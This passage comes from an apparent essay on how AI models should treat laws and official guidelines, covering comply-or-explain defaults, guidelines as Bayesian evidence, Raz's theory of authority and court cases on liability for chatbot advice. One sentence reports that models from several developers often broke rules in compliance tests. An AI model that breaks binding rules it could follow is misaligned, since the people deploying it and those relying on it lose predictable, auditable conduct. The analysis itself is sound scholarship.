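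The rule works less well when the model is only giving advice. If a developer treats every recommendation in a clinical guideline as binding, the model has to fail whenever the guideline doesn't fit the patient. But a doctor who departs from an advisory guideline for a good reason isn't circumventing it.

The three companies' positions differ more over unusual cases than over ordinary crimes such as fraud, which none of them wants a model to help with. Anthropic's text gives Claude the clearest grounds to refuse if a government lawfully ordered something monstrous. If a model wrongly concluded that a harmless order was monstrous, OpenAI's and Microsoft's texts would probably do more to contain the mistake. All three texts are statements of intent, and in the compliance tests described earlier, models from several developers often broke rules they could have followed.

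### Defaults and evidence

A natural starting point is to give each document the same authority over the model that it has over human practitioners. Law would then set a minimum standard, and most guidelines and curricula would serve as defaults.

British companies have used a default of this kind, known as "comply or explain", since the Cadbury report of 1992 led to its adoption. A listed company can depart from the corporate governance code if it tells its shareholders why. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that compliance had grown, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Shareholders seem to have done little about it.

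A language model can produce a better-written explanation in seconds, which makes the problem worse. Its reason for departing from the document should therefore cite something a person can verify, such as the hip fracture in the patient's record. The developer also needs to have a sample of departures checked, and to give the reviewer enough time to check them properly. Without these checks, a default that the model can override by giving a reason gradually stops constraining it.

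Treating the document as evidence removes even this burden of explanation. The model asks how much a recommendation should change its estimate of what is right. In the language of probability,

odds after = odds before × P(recommended | right) / P(recommended | wrong)

where the fraction compares how likely the committee is to recommend a treatment that is right for the patient with how likely it is to recommend one that is wrong. Suppose the model starts out thinking it equally likely that drug A is right or wrong for a patient. If a careful committee recommends 80% of right treatments and 20% of wrong ones, the fraction is 4, and the model should now be 80% confident in drug A. If a committee recommends whatever a minister wants, it is just as likely to recommend a wrong treatment as a right one. The fraction is 1, and the model should still be 50% confident.

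This handles capture, because a captured body loses influence without anyone having to ban it. It also explains why the CDC's old pages can deserve more trust than its new ones. But the calculation needs figures that nobody has measured for most issuing bodies. If the model has already learned about the trials the committee used, it may also count them twice, once directly and once through the recommendation.

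A model that treats the document only as evidence is also harder to predict and audit. A hospital can more easily check whether a model followed a guideline than whether it gave the guideline the right weight. Users who want a particular drug can keep supplying arguments for it until those arguments outweigh the guideline.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people should normally follow an authority, rather than treat its directives as advice, if they would then act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by judging for themselves. The directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons. A patient who can't read a trial report does better to follow a doctor, and an average doctor will often do better to follow a guideline than to reread the trials.

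How much authority a clinical guideline should have over a model therefore depends partly on how good the model is. A weak model should follow the guideline closely, but one that reliably recognised exceptions, like Model B in the earlier example, would do better with more freedom. A later system might therefore need to follow the same guideline less strictly than a model from 2024. However, nobody has shown that current models can reliably recognise exceptions with real patients. Until someone does, it seems better for models to follow guidelines by default and give checkable reasons for any departure.

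Law is different because much of it sets rules rather than reporting conclusions about what is best. If the income tax rate is 20%, people owe 20% whether or not that is the ideal rate, and a tax assistant that calculated a fairer rate instead would be useless. A better model might find more flaws in the tax code, but it would have no more right to amend it.

### Who answers for harm when the model followed the document

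A model can't pay damages, so a person or organisation has to answer for any harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents to research a market, design a product and prepare a pitch to investors. The agents might breach a website's terms, copy a patented invention or exaggerate a forecast. Because they are not legal persons and act without supervision, it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for their actions as an employer would be for its staff. Legal alignment would make such breaches rarer, but it does not mainly address who is liable for those that remain.

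A company can be held liable when its chatbot misstates the company's own documents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although a page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

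The question is harder when the model repeats the document correctly and the document is wrong. Following accepted practice usually, but not always, protects a doctor from a negligence claim. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists had not tested a woman for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The Washington Supreme Court held them liable anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved much of her sight. Courts have seldom followed the decision, but it means a doctor can't assume that "the model followed the guideline" will be a complete defence, especially if the patient's record gave a clear reason to depart from it.

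A developer's liability may depend on whether the document was binding. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves that the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. A developer whose system had to follow a statute could use this defence, but one who chose to follow an advisory guideline probably could not. That seems fair, since the developer could have allowed for exceptions to the guideline.

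A member of the public who relies on an official source may have nobody to sue. Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated form and advice based on a rule that Congress had already changed. He followed the advice and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the money. US law also bars most claims against the federal government for misrepresentation. Someone who loses a benefit because America.gov used an outdated page could easily end up in the same position, even though the site had promised answers only from official sources.
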